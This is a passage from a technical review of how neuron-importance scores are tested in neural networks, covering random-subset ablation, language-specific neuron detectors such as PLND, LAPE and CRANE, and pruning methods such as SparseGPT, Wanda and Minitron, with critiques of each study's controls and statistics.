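Scores can also come from experiments that remove many neurons together. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR. It zeroes a random 5 or 10 percent of a model's components, records the output for an input, and repeats this with many random subsets. A linear regression then finds the score $w_i$ for each component and the constant $w_0$ that best fit

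$$\text{output after removing } C \approx w_0 + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i$$

The method needs only forward passes, but a great many of them:

| Network | Components | Random removals | Compared with removing each component once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 22 times as many |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 4.4 times as many |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 200,000 | 2.4 times as many |

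COAR therefore offers better predictions for sets, not a faster way to do sequential ablation. On new random subsets in all three networks, its predictions correlated more closely with the measured outputs than did predictions from single removals, first-order estimates or two methods based on integrated gradients. An ordinary regression for the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama 2 7B would need at least that many removals, unless it assumed something about the scores, such as that most are close to zero.

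A COAR score estimates the average effect of removing a component when a random share $p$ of the others is also missing. For $\min(1, a+b)$, removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 only if $b$ is also gone, so its score is $p$. For $ab$, removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 only if $b$ is still there, so its score is $1-p$. At $p = 0.05$, adding the scores of $a$ and $b$ predicts a drop of 0.1 for $\min(1, a+b)$ and 1.9 for $ab$ when both neurons are removed, but the true drop is 1 in both cases. For $\min(1, a+b)$, the regression detects that $a$ and $b$ matter, which single ablation misses, but it greatly underestimates the effect of removing both.

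At $p = 0.5$ each neuron gets a score of 0.5 and both totals are right. Integrated gradients gives the same shares on the joint path. In a real model, though, removing half the neurons would probably do so much damage that we could learn little about the intact network from the scores. Small random subsets rarely include both neurons of any particular pair, so good predictions for such subsets don't guarantee good predictions for a set chosen because its members do the same job.

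*Everybody Prune Now* (2024) applies a similar idea to pruning language models. Its method, Bonsai, scores parts of a model by measuring how well many smaller versions of the model perform. This requires only forward passes, so it saves the memory that a backward pass needs. After being halved by Bonsai and trained further, LLaMA-1 7B outperformed versions pruned with two gradient-based methods. *Everybody Prune Now* attributes this to testing the smaller versions directly, but notes that the competing methods used cruder scores to save memory. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing parts together.

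Random removal can also be used to check a finished set of scores. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into simple components and gives each an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. It requires the model's output to be preserved when any subset of the unimportant components is removed, and tests this by scaling each component by a random factor between its importance and 1. Removing all the unimportant components at once would be a weaker test, because two components that contribute 1 and −1 cancel and would pass, even though removing either one alone changes the output. The stricter condition also prevents a method from labelling both neurons in $\min(1, a+b)$ unimportant.

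## Switching off the detected neurons as a group

Researchers usually evaluate parallel detectors with a group test instead of a neuron-by-neuron comparison with sequential ablation, which PLND still lacks. They switch off all the detected neurons together, do the same to an equal number of random neurons, and compare the damage. This can show whether the detector has found something the model depends on, but it can't confirm any single neuron's score because the result includes every interaction between the removed neurons.

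### PLND's knock-outs

Zhao and colleagues ran the test on Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, and on Mistral 7B Instruct. They detected neurons with web text from the OSCAR corpus, then measured how well each model summarised articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, averaged over the four languages:

| Model | Intact | Random neurons removed | Detected neurons removed |
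|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 26.6 | 26.7 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | 25.8 | 25.7 | 0.21 |

Each detected set contains only about 0.13 percent of the neurons, but when it was switched off, the models no longer wrote meaningful text in its language. The reported results cover only each set's effect on its own language, so switching off the French set might have damaged the models' English just as much.

Further experiments did include English. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's early layers convert text from any language into a common form, its middle layers solve the task largely in English, and its last layers translate the answer back. They removed each language's neurons from one part of the model at a time, then tested that language and English. In Vicuna, the average scores were:

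| Task | Neurons removed from | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Nowhere | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| | Early layers | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| | Middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 |
| | Last layers | 57.9 | 52.8 |
| Knowledge questions | Nowhere | 57.8 | 39.5 |
| | Attention in middle layers | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| | Feed-forward blocks in middle layers | 57.5 | 37.5 |

Switching off the detected neurons in the early layers hardly lowered English scores, which fits the idea that these neurons are language-specific. In the middle layers, English scores fell as much as those of the other languages on reading comprehension and far more on knowledge questions. The clearest case was switching off the Spanish set in the middle layers, which cut reading comprehension from 55.7 to 28.6 in Spanish and from 57.5 to 29.5 in English.

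Zhao and colleagues take the English losses as evidence that the middle layers reason in English. That may be right, but then the neurons that PLND detected on Spanish text are not specific to Spanish. The hypothesis is also hard to refute with these experiments, because it can attribute selective damage to a language-specific stage and general damage to a shared one.

Zhao and colleagues had some freedom in setting the boundaries between the stages. They chose them by testing reading comprehension in Chinese, looking for a large loss in Chinese and a small one in English. In Vicuna, removing the Chinese neurons from the first eight layers lowered the Chinese score by 10.6 points, but removing them from the first six lowered it by only 0.4. They chose eight, and the average in the table includes the Chinese result that guided this choice. The scores for German and Spanish, which played no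 part in the choice, fell by 9.6 and 3.3 points.

On arithmetic problems, removing Mistral's detected neurons from the middle layers lowered the English score from 46.0 to 38.2, but removing random neurons from the same layers lowered it almost as much, to 39.2. The detected neurons mattered more in the other languages, where the average score was 18.4 after removing them and 24.0 after removing random ones. The test has 250 problems per language, so each single-language score has a standard error of about three points.

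### What the random control rules out

The random-removal test shows that a model can lose a random 0.13 percent of its neurons and still work, so the detected set must contain something necessary, though possibly very little. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that masking three neurons raised Gemma-7B's perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. A random 0.13 percent of a model's neurons includes at least one of three given neurons in about 0.4 percent of draws. A detected set of three such neurons and hundreds of useless ones would therefore pass the test as well as a set in which every neuron matters.

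The test is equally uninformative about the ranking, because reversing the order of the scores within the set changes neither the set nor the result. A detector can also miss many important neurons and still pass, because the experiment leaves them on. If it has missed 100, a random 0.13 percent of neurons includes at least one of them in only about 12 percent of draws, and switching that one off may do no visible harm if others can replace it. Switching off the next group down the ranking is a better check for misses.

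The comparison also favours the detector because PLND selects feed-forward neurons that write long vectors into the residual stream, while most random neurons write short ones. Switching off 20 neurons in a layer whose vectors are at right angles to each other changes the layer's output by about 22 if each vector has length 5, but by about 2.2 if each has length 0.5. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the size of the change, regardless of what information the neurons carried.

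### Stronger controls

A fairer control group would contain random neurons from the same layers with similar activations and output weights. If no neurons outside the detected set write vectors as long as those inside it, the experimenter can subtract random vectors of the same length instead.

Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its mean, is another useful control because PLND may select neurons that supply a large constant, like the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. If the damage disappears under mean ablation, the neurons were supplying a constant that the model relies on rather than processing French. The PLND knock-outs described here all set activations to zero.

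Testing whether neurons are specific to one function requires measuring other functions too. For languages, this means switching off each language's set of neurons in turn and testing every language each time. If the sets are specific, switching one off causes a large loss in its own language and small losses in the others. The test should also include tasks that need little language, such as arithmetic in digits. Researchers have also switched off groups of neurons associated with safety behaviour, and those experiments need the same controls.

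A dose-response curve shows how the damage grows as more neurons are switched off. If only three neurons matter, the curve jumps when they are switched off and then stays flat. If hundreds contribute, it should rise more gradually, although interactions between neurons can also cause a jump. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* found sudden collapses instead of gradual decline. Switching off separate bands of the ranking, such as the first hundred neurons and then only the second hundred, also tests whether a higher score predicts more damage. The experiment on 122 groups in Qwen3-1.7B did this, and higher scores predicted more damage on average.

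### Shared and exclusive neurons in 20 models

Chen and colleagues applied the later version of PLND to 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They removed either the shared neurons, which are detected in all six languages, or the "exclusive" ones, which are the rest of the neurons detected for a given language. Perplexity rose sharply in both cases, but barely changed when they removed the same number of random neurons.

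They then compared the two groups by the damage per neuron:

$$\mathrm{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{shared}\,/\,N_{shared}}{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{exclusive}\,/\,N^{\ell}_{exclusive}}$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}$ is the rise in perplexity on language $\ell$, and $N$ is the number of neurons removed. In older models, such as LLaMA-1 7B and the Qwen1.5 series, the two groups mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the other group. Chen and colleagues conclude that shared neurons in newer models have become "language-agnostic" and support a form of abstract thought.

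Perplexity exaggerates the contrast because it is the exponential of the loss. In a model with a perplexity of 10, a removal that raises the loss by 1 raises perplexity by about 17, while one that raises the loss by 10 raises perplexity by about 220,000. A tenfold difference in damage measured by loss becomes a nearly 13,000-fold difference measured by perplexity.

Dividing by the number of neurons also assumes that they contribute roughly equally. A few critical neurons could account for the whole effect of a shared set, and neurons that are highly active on every text are the most likely to be selected in all six languages. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* examined some of the same model families but counts neurons differently, so it is unclear whether its critical neurons are in these sets. Chen and colleagues could test whether a few neurons cause most of the damage by switching off the shared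 set again while leaving its most damaging neurons on. Even if the damage is spread widely, it shows only that the neurons are necessary in every language. They could just as well handle punctuation or the start of a text as abstract reasoning.

Newer models also have a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons, and within groups of similar models this ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with multilingual ability. Some groups contain only three models, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. In a group that small, anything that changed steadily from one release to the next would correlate strongly with ability.

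### Training the detected neurons

Both studies also trained only the detected neurons. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral 7B 400 documents in one language at a time and averaged the results over four tasks:

| Language tested | No training | Random neurons trained | Detected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
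| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

The detected neurons clearly responded better to training. But English gained 3.5 points, more than any language the model trained on, even though the training text contained no English. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to neurons having clearly separate functions. The gain seems easier to explain if the detected neurons are used for several languages, as the middle-layer knock-outs also suggest.

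Chen and colleagues trained three Llama models on 100,000 documents per language. The table gives the average gain on arithmetic problems in five languages, in percentage points:

| Model | Shared | Exclusive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, training the exclusive neurons raised the average by 4.0 points, while training random ones lowered it by 0.6. Gains on a broader test of knowledge were at most 1.7 points. Training random neurons in the 3B model raised the German score by 6.0 points, which indicates how noisy a single language's result is.

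These results make the detected neurons a good choice for efficient training, but they don't show that the neurons already handled the language. A neuron with large activations and output weights changes the layer's output more for the same adjustment to its input weights, so training it has more effect. A control with random neurons should therefore also be run at higher learning rates.

### Choosing training text by neuron scores

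*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* instead uses the scores to select pretraining data. For each text, it lists the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B. It then ranks candidate training texts by how much their lists overlap with those of examples from a target benchmark. The researchers kept the top 30 billion of 150 billion tokens and trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on them. Accuracy averaged 49.8 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 44.9 percent for a random selection and 48.8 percent for BETR, a method that compares texts by their embeddings.

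To explain the gain, the researchers removed the 20 neurons per layer that their method had selected using 10,000 random inputs, about 0.12 percent of the model's neurons. Average accuracy fell from 60.6 to 37.1 percent, whereas removing 20 random neurons per layer left it at 60.4 percent. Guessing would score about 29 percent on these benchmarks, so the model lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

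They chose these neurons on random inputs, so the result doesn't show whether the neurons are specific to a task. The knock-out of fewer than 30 neurons described earlier does test this, because those neurons were scored by how well they distinguished HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, from random text. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on HellaSwag but by 34.3 points, from 36.3 to 2.0 percent, on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The neurons that best distinguished HellaSwag texts were therefore at least as necessary for other tasks.

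None of this undermines the method for selecting data, which needs neurons that respond differently to different kinds of text. Such neurons can identify useful training text even if they don't cause the model's performance on it.

### Detectors that count activations

Some detectors don't estimate the effect of ablation at all. The best known is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. For each feed-forward neuron, it measures the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ for which the activation function gives a positive value. It then rescales these shares to sum to one and computes their entropy:

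$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of French tokens and 5 percent of tokens in each of three other languages. Dividing these rates by their sum gives 0.8 for French and 0.067 for each of the others, so the entropy is 0.72. A neuron that is active on 60 percent of tokens in all four languages has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum. LAPE selects the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that are not often active in any language.

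PLND could do the reverse. It would select the second neuron in all four languages if that neuron's output vector were long enough on every text, and it might reject the first because its output vector was short. LAPE ignores output weights, so setting all of a neuron's output weights to zero would leave its LAPE score unchanged, even though ablating the neuron would then have no effect.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless found a clearer pattern of language-specific damage than the PLND studies. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and the multilingual model BLOOM, removing one language's neurons at a time and measuring perplexity in every language. The largest increases were mostly in the language whose neurons had been removed. Removing random neurons produced no such pattern, and removing neurons selected by a version of LAPE based on average activations did more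 damage to other languages.

GPT-4 also rated LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Removing the French neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50, for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29 and for Chinese from 4.30 to 3.69. The French neurons matter most for French, but the other two languages also depend on them. Perplexity showed a similar pattern. As more French neurons were removed, up to 10 percent of neurons, perplexity rose steeply for French, also rose for Spanish, and changed relatively little for the other languages.

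LAPE passes the group knock-out test even though it does not estimate the effect of ablation. This is another reason not to treat success on that test as evidence that a score approximates ablation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a neuron as language-specific even if several languages share it, provided the entropy is low. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that the results depend heavily on the thresholds and that the sets of neurons differ in size between languages, which makes languages hard to compare. In LLaMA-2 70B, for example, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other languages. The code study therefore selected the same number of neurons for every language.

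Writing systems are another complication. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons that Tang and colleagues found belong to both languages, probably because the two share characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, argues in its title that script matters more than linguistic structure. Testing one language in two scripts, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters, would help separate the effects of script from those of linguistic structure.

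### The dispute over language neurons

If a small set of neurons handles a language, strengthening those neurons might improve the model's performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They fine-tuned the models on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while holding each language's neurons at fixed values, such as their averages on Wikipedia text in that language.

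The models did not improve consistently. Setting the LAPE neurons to their averages changed Llama's accuracy on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, from 80.5 to 79.5 percent in Vietnamese, from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu. Fine-tuning the language neurons didn't help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. However, every version also trained the attention layers, and this may have been enough to learn the task, so that training the neurons added little.

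Mondal and colleagues also report that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity but doesn't significantly degrade performance on tasks. Their own results support this for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where the model has to answer a question about a passage. The next table gives the percentage of XQuAD answers that matched exactly, using LAPE neurons:

| Model and language | Intact | Neurons at their averages | Neurons at zero |
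|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 35 | 22 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 24 | 14 |

So the neurons matter for this task, even though holding them at typical values rarely helps. A model can depend on a neuron's normal response to each word without benefiting from a constant value in its place.

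Mondal and colleagues tried a second detector, which ranks neurons by how often their activations exceed a high percentile. It selected mostly different neurons, and setting those to zero changed the XQuAD results by only a few points. At most one of the two lists can be close to a complete list of the neurons that matter for a language.

*Language Arithmetics* argues that the method of intervention was the problem. It adds a neuron's average activation in the target language to the neuron's current activation, which preserves the neuron's response to the text. Across 21 languages and four tasks, this mostly left performance unchanged or improved it modestly, by up to 10 to 20 percent. The paper gives three reasons why its results differ from those of Mondal and colleagues: it tested more varied languages, added to activations instead of replacing them, and did not fine-tune on the task beforehand.

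However, the gains were not always specific to the language whose neurons were boosted. Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers boosted the neurons of almost any language, and some Romance and Germanic languages improved when they boosted those of Chinese and Tibetan. Boosting random neurons by similar amounts would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right ones.

The same study has stronger evidence that the neurons influence which language a model writes in. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions in one language while switching off that language's neurons and boosting those of another. With 5 percent of neurons selected, the model answered in the second language 55.4 percent of the time when they boosted neurons by adding to their activations, and 42.8 percent when they replaced the activations instead. When they switched off only the English neurons,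 the model still answered some English questions in English and others in Spanish, French or Russian. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that amplification worked better with LAPE neurons than with a baseline set that overlapped more between languages.

### Testing causal relevance

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it, and they define language neurons by the damage that removing them causes. Their method uses relevance propagation to estimate each neuron's contribution to the output on many texts. It then selects neurons whose contributions in one language have high kurtosis, which means that a few texts account for much of the variation. Kurtosis doesn't change if all of a neuron's contributions become ten times larger, so this score doesn't estimate the size of an ablation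 effect either. The only causal evidence comes from switching off the selected neurons as a group afterward.

They removed neurons from LLaMA2-7B and tested each language with a different multiple-choice benchmark. Each random set has as many neurons as the detected sets for the language in its row. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
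| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

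Switching off the neurons LAPE detected did less damage than switching off random ones in all nine comparisons. This doesn't contradict the results of Tang and colleagues, who measured perplexity and free-form answers, because a neuron may help the model write Vietnamese words without affecting its choice between four options.

CRANE's sets did much more damage, but only the Vietnamese set clearly hurt its own language more than the others. Random guessing scores 25 percent on all three benchmarks. Removing the English set eliminated 53 percent of the model's accuracy above that level in English, 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese. Removing the Chinese set hurt Chinese less than removing random neurons did, although Le and Li write that CRANE outperforms random selection in every setting.

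Using a different benchmark for each language makes the comparison harder to interpret, since the benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty. The Vietnamese benchmark, Belebele, exists in 122 language variants, so all three languages could have been tested with the same questions.

CRANE did better in two other tests. For open questions in Chinese, removing its Chinese set lowered the average rating from 2.37 to 1.47, while removing random neurons lowered it to 2.16. Le and Li also took the neurons they had found in the base LLaMA2-7B model and removed them from the chat version. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. This is the selective pattern they were looking for, but they report no random control for the chat model.

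A newer detector outperforms LAPE on the kind of test used to evaluate LAPE. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, using equal numbers of neurons. Averaged over seven languages, removing the newer detector's single-language neurons raised the loss in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as removing LAPE's did on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a set of translated sentences. LAPE therefore missed neurons that mattered more than many of those it selected, which a comparison with random neurons could not have shown.

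The new method also detects neurons that serve two or three languages. Of the neurons it found for Chinese, 57.6 percent are shared with Japanese. A search for neurons that serve only Chinese would miss these, and removing them should damage the model's Japanese as well. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examines more generally which training conditions lead a model to develop dedicated neurons for any domain.

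## Accuracy of pruned networks, with and without retraining

Pruning removes the neurons or weights with the lowest scores, so it tests the bottom of a ranking, while switching off detected neurons tests the top. If a score approximates ablation well, the pruned network should lose little accuracy. Pruning papers report accuracy after pruning far more often than they compare scores with ablation. But accuracy also depends on how the cuts are spread over the network, whether the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate, and how long the pruned network trains afterwards.

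### Pruning without retraining

In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed half the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on one processor. The model's perplexity fell from 8.35 to 8.21. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in each layer, raised it to about 43,000. Average accuracy on five tests was 70.3 percent for the intact model, 70.5 percent after SparseGPT and 31.1 percent after magnitude pruning. SparseGPT degraded small models more, raising the perplexity of the 125-million-parameter version of OPT from 27.7 to 36.9.

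SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights as it goes, so this comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from choosing better weights to remove. Wanda makes no adjustment. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of several models with each method and measured perplexity:

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
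| LLaMA-1 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

At this level, Wanda matched SparseGPT by choosing well which weights to remove, without updating the remaining ones. Excluding the forward pass, computing its scores for LLaMA-1 7B took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

It would be natural to credit Wanda's more faithful score, which is exact for the effect of deleting one weight on its layer's output. A further experiment complicates this. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-1 7B with three scores and varied which weights compete with each other for removal. They made no adjustments to the surviving weights:

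| Score | Whole layer | Weights with the same output | Weights with the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT's score | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda's score | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

The three numbers in the last column are identical because weights with the same input share the same activation norm, so all three scores rank them by magnitude. Comparing only weights that share an input closes 84 percent of the gap between magnitude pruning's 17.29 and Wanda's 7.26, without any activation data. Magnitude pruning fails so badly mainly because it compares weights whose inputs have very different scales.

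Wanda's results show that the most faithful choice of weights can give a worse network. Removing the lowest-scoring weights across the whole layer gives the smallest possible sum of squared effects. Removing the same fraction for each output can't give a smaller sum, yet it gives a perplexity of 7.26, compared with 7.95 for the layer-wide choice. The difference must come from interactions among the deleted weights and from the response of later layers, which the sum leaves out.

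Adjusting the remaining weights helps more at higher sparsity (the share of weights removed). At 50 percent sparsity, it did not improve Wanda's results. At 70 percent, it reduced LLaMA-1 7B's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, still far above the intact model's 5.68.

### Where one-pass scores stand now

Newer comparisons show the same dependence on sparsity. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) removed 60 percent of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B without retraining. On its overall measure of retained ability, SparseGPT scored 75.8 and Wanda 62.5. SparseGPT's results also varied more with the choice of calibration text, which the paper tentatively attributes to the weight adjustments. At low sparsity, pruning does little damage, so there is little to compare. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate models' reasoning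 on competition mathematics problems. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the average rating was 2.50 for the intact model and 2.63 after Wanda removed 20 percent of the weights.

*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that Wanda++ achieves up to 32 percent lower perplexity than Wanda by using gradients computed within each transformer layer. However, Wanda++ also optimises each layer to reduce the change in its output, so a better ranking of weights may account for only part of the gain.

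*QK-Wanda* (2026) tests more directly whether accurate local scores help. It prunes only the query and key matrices. Because attention depends on the product of queries and keys, the method scores the two matrices together, whereas Wanda scores each by its own output. Across 15 models and nine levels of sparsity, it reduced the error in query-key scores in 133 of 135 comparisons with Wanda, but reduced perplexity on WikiText-2 in only 103 of the 135. It raised average accuracy in 30 of 45 comparisons. At 80 percent sparsity, its perplexity was higher than Wanda's on all four Llama 3 models, although its local error was lower on three of them. Better local accuracy therefore usually, but not always, produced a better model.

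### Loss after pruning and accuracy after retraining

Many engineers retrain a pruned network to recover its accuracy. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* tests whether low loss right after pruning predicts high accuracy after retraining. Its oracle is the set of neurons or weights whose joint removal raises the training loss least. This standard is stricter than ranking them by single ablations, because measuring the whole set accounts for every interaction within it.

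The researchers trained 37,000 models. In the main experiments they took a trained network, removed half the filters in the chosen layers, recorded the training loss, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on test images. They call each choice of what to remove a mask. If the oracle works, masks with lower loss should lead to higher accuracy after retraining, so Kendall's coefficient between loss and accuracy should be clearly negative.

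The smallest network, LeNet5-Mini, recognises handwritten digits and has ten filters in each of three convolutional layers. There are only 252 ways to remove five filters from one layer, so the researchers could try them all. For the larger networks they drew masks at random:

| Network | Layers pruned by half | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5-Mini | One | −0.51, −0.51 and −0.60 |
| LeNet5-Mini | Two | −0.05, −0.01 and −0.26 |
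| LeNet5-Mini | Three | −0.14 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | Most | 0.02 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | All convolutional | 0.01 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Most | 0.19 |

For one layer of the small network, the mask with the lower loss led to the more accurate network in 75 to 80 percent of pairs. The relation was stronger when the researchers removed only two of the ten filters, with coefficients from −0.60 to −0.76. It broke down when they removed eight, with coefficients of +0.24, −0.44 and −0.09. The paper also describes the results for two and three layers as exhaustive, but there are 63,504 ways to remove half the filters from each of two layers, which is more than the total number of models in the study. The reported significance levels are consistent with samples of about 1,000 masks.

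In ResNet56, VGG19 and ResNet18, the loss after pruning did not predict the final accuracy. The correlation between the two also weakened when the researchers gave LeNet5-Mini harder images, more layers or more filters. They conclude that oracle pruning stopped working as tasks and networks became more complex.

Results for two transformers are similar but add little evidence. For the image classifier ViT-B/16, the researchers tried ten random masks and found a coefficient of 0.16, with 26 of 45 pairs in the wrong order. All ten pruned networks had losses between 6.98 and 7.07. Assigning equal probability to each of the 1,000 classes would give a loss of ln 1000 = 6.91, so the pruned networks were no better than guessing. Small differences between such losses are weak evidence of which mask kept the more useful parts.

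The other model was TinyLLaVA-3.1B, which answers questions about images. Four pruning methods each reduced it to 2 billion parameters. These four versions form six pairs, and in five of them the version with the lower loss had the lower average score after retraining. The printed averages are the sum of five test scores divided by four. Dividing by five instead gives averages from 61.0 to 61.4, compared with 61.7 for the intact model, and turns one of the five pairs into a tie. The researchers retrained each version only once, so differences of 0.4 points or less could easily be chance.

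### Random masks and the true oracle

The results for the larger networks have a more general limitation. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the correlation over all masks, but almost all masks are mediocre. The oracle is an extreme mask, so we may learn little about it from the correlation among typical masks.

Suppose a layer has 64 filters, of which 32 can be removed harmlessly and the other 32 each add 1 unit of damage when removed. Removing a random half does 16 units of damage on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The best of 1,000 random masks does about 9 or 10 units, while the true oracle removes only the harmless filters and does none. Suppose also that each unit of damage lowers accuracy after retraining by 0.05 percentage points, and that chance in the retraining adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Kendall's coefficient between damage and retrained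 accuracy among random masks is then only about −0.13, which the paper would classify as invalid because it requires a coefficient below −0.2, but the oracle's network would still be 0.8 points more accurate on average than one from a random mask.

This is also another possible explanation for the difference between small and large networks. In a layer of ten filters, removing one vital filter changes the loss a great deal. When a mask removes hundreds of filters, good and bad choices largely average out, so the differences between random masks are smaller relative to the noise from retraining.

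The paper acknowledges that it doesn't try to find the true oracle in large networks. It reports that a random mask led to higher accuracy than the sampled mask with the lowest loss 25 percent of the time in ResNet56, 71 percent in VGG19 and 37 percent in ResNet18. Each figure depends on the final accuracy of that one lowest-loss mask, so if loss and accuracy were unrelated, any percentage from 0 to 100 would be about equally likely. The 71 percent is therefore not evidence that the oracle does worse than chance.

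Two further experiments used ResNet50 on CIFAR-100. One compared the scores of the removed filters with final accuracy. The Kendall coefficient was 0.046 for first-order scores and −0.006 for magnitude. Neither differs significantly from zero, though the paper takes their signs to mean that magnitude behaves as expected and the first-order score doesn't. The other experiment pruned in five steps with retraining after each, and none of its 20 coefficients exceeded 0.12 in absolute value.

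The conclusion may still be right for many networks. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* cites earlier reports that magnitude or even random pruning can match more elaborate scores after retraining, and those comparisons did use masks selected by the scores. A decisive experiment would construct masks with losses ranging from the lowest a search can find to the highest, and retrain the network several times with each mask.

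The paper makes an exception for pruning without retraining, where SparseGPT and related methods clearly beat magnitude pruning. As a practical alternative to the oracle, it also suggests comparing candidates by retraining each one briefly, because accuracy after 10 percent of the retraining was highly correlated with accuracy after all of it.

### Width pruning with distillation

Developers of production models do much the same. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) introduced NVIDIA's Minitron method, which was used to shrink a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 and 4 billion parameters. Minitron mainly prunes width, removing feed-forward neurons, attention heads and entries of the residual stream while keeping most or all of the layers. It then retrains the smaller model by distillation, so that the smaller model reproduces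 the original's output probabilities.

Minitron scores each neuron by the size of its activations on 1,024 samples. It uses only forward passes because Muralidharan and colleagues considered gradients too computationally demanding at this scale. Although the score ignores the neuron's output weights, the pruned 8-billion-parameter model reached 63.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after retraining on 94 billion tokens. An earlier NVIDIA model of similar size, trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, reached 54.7 percent.

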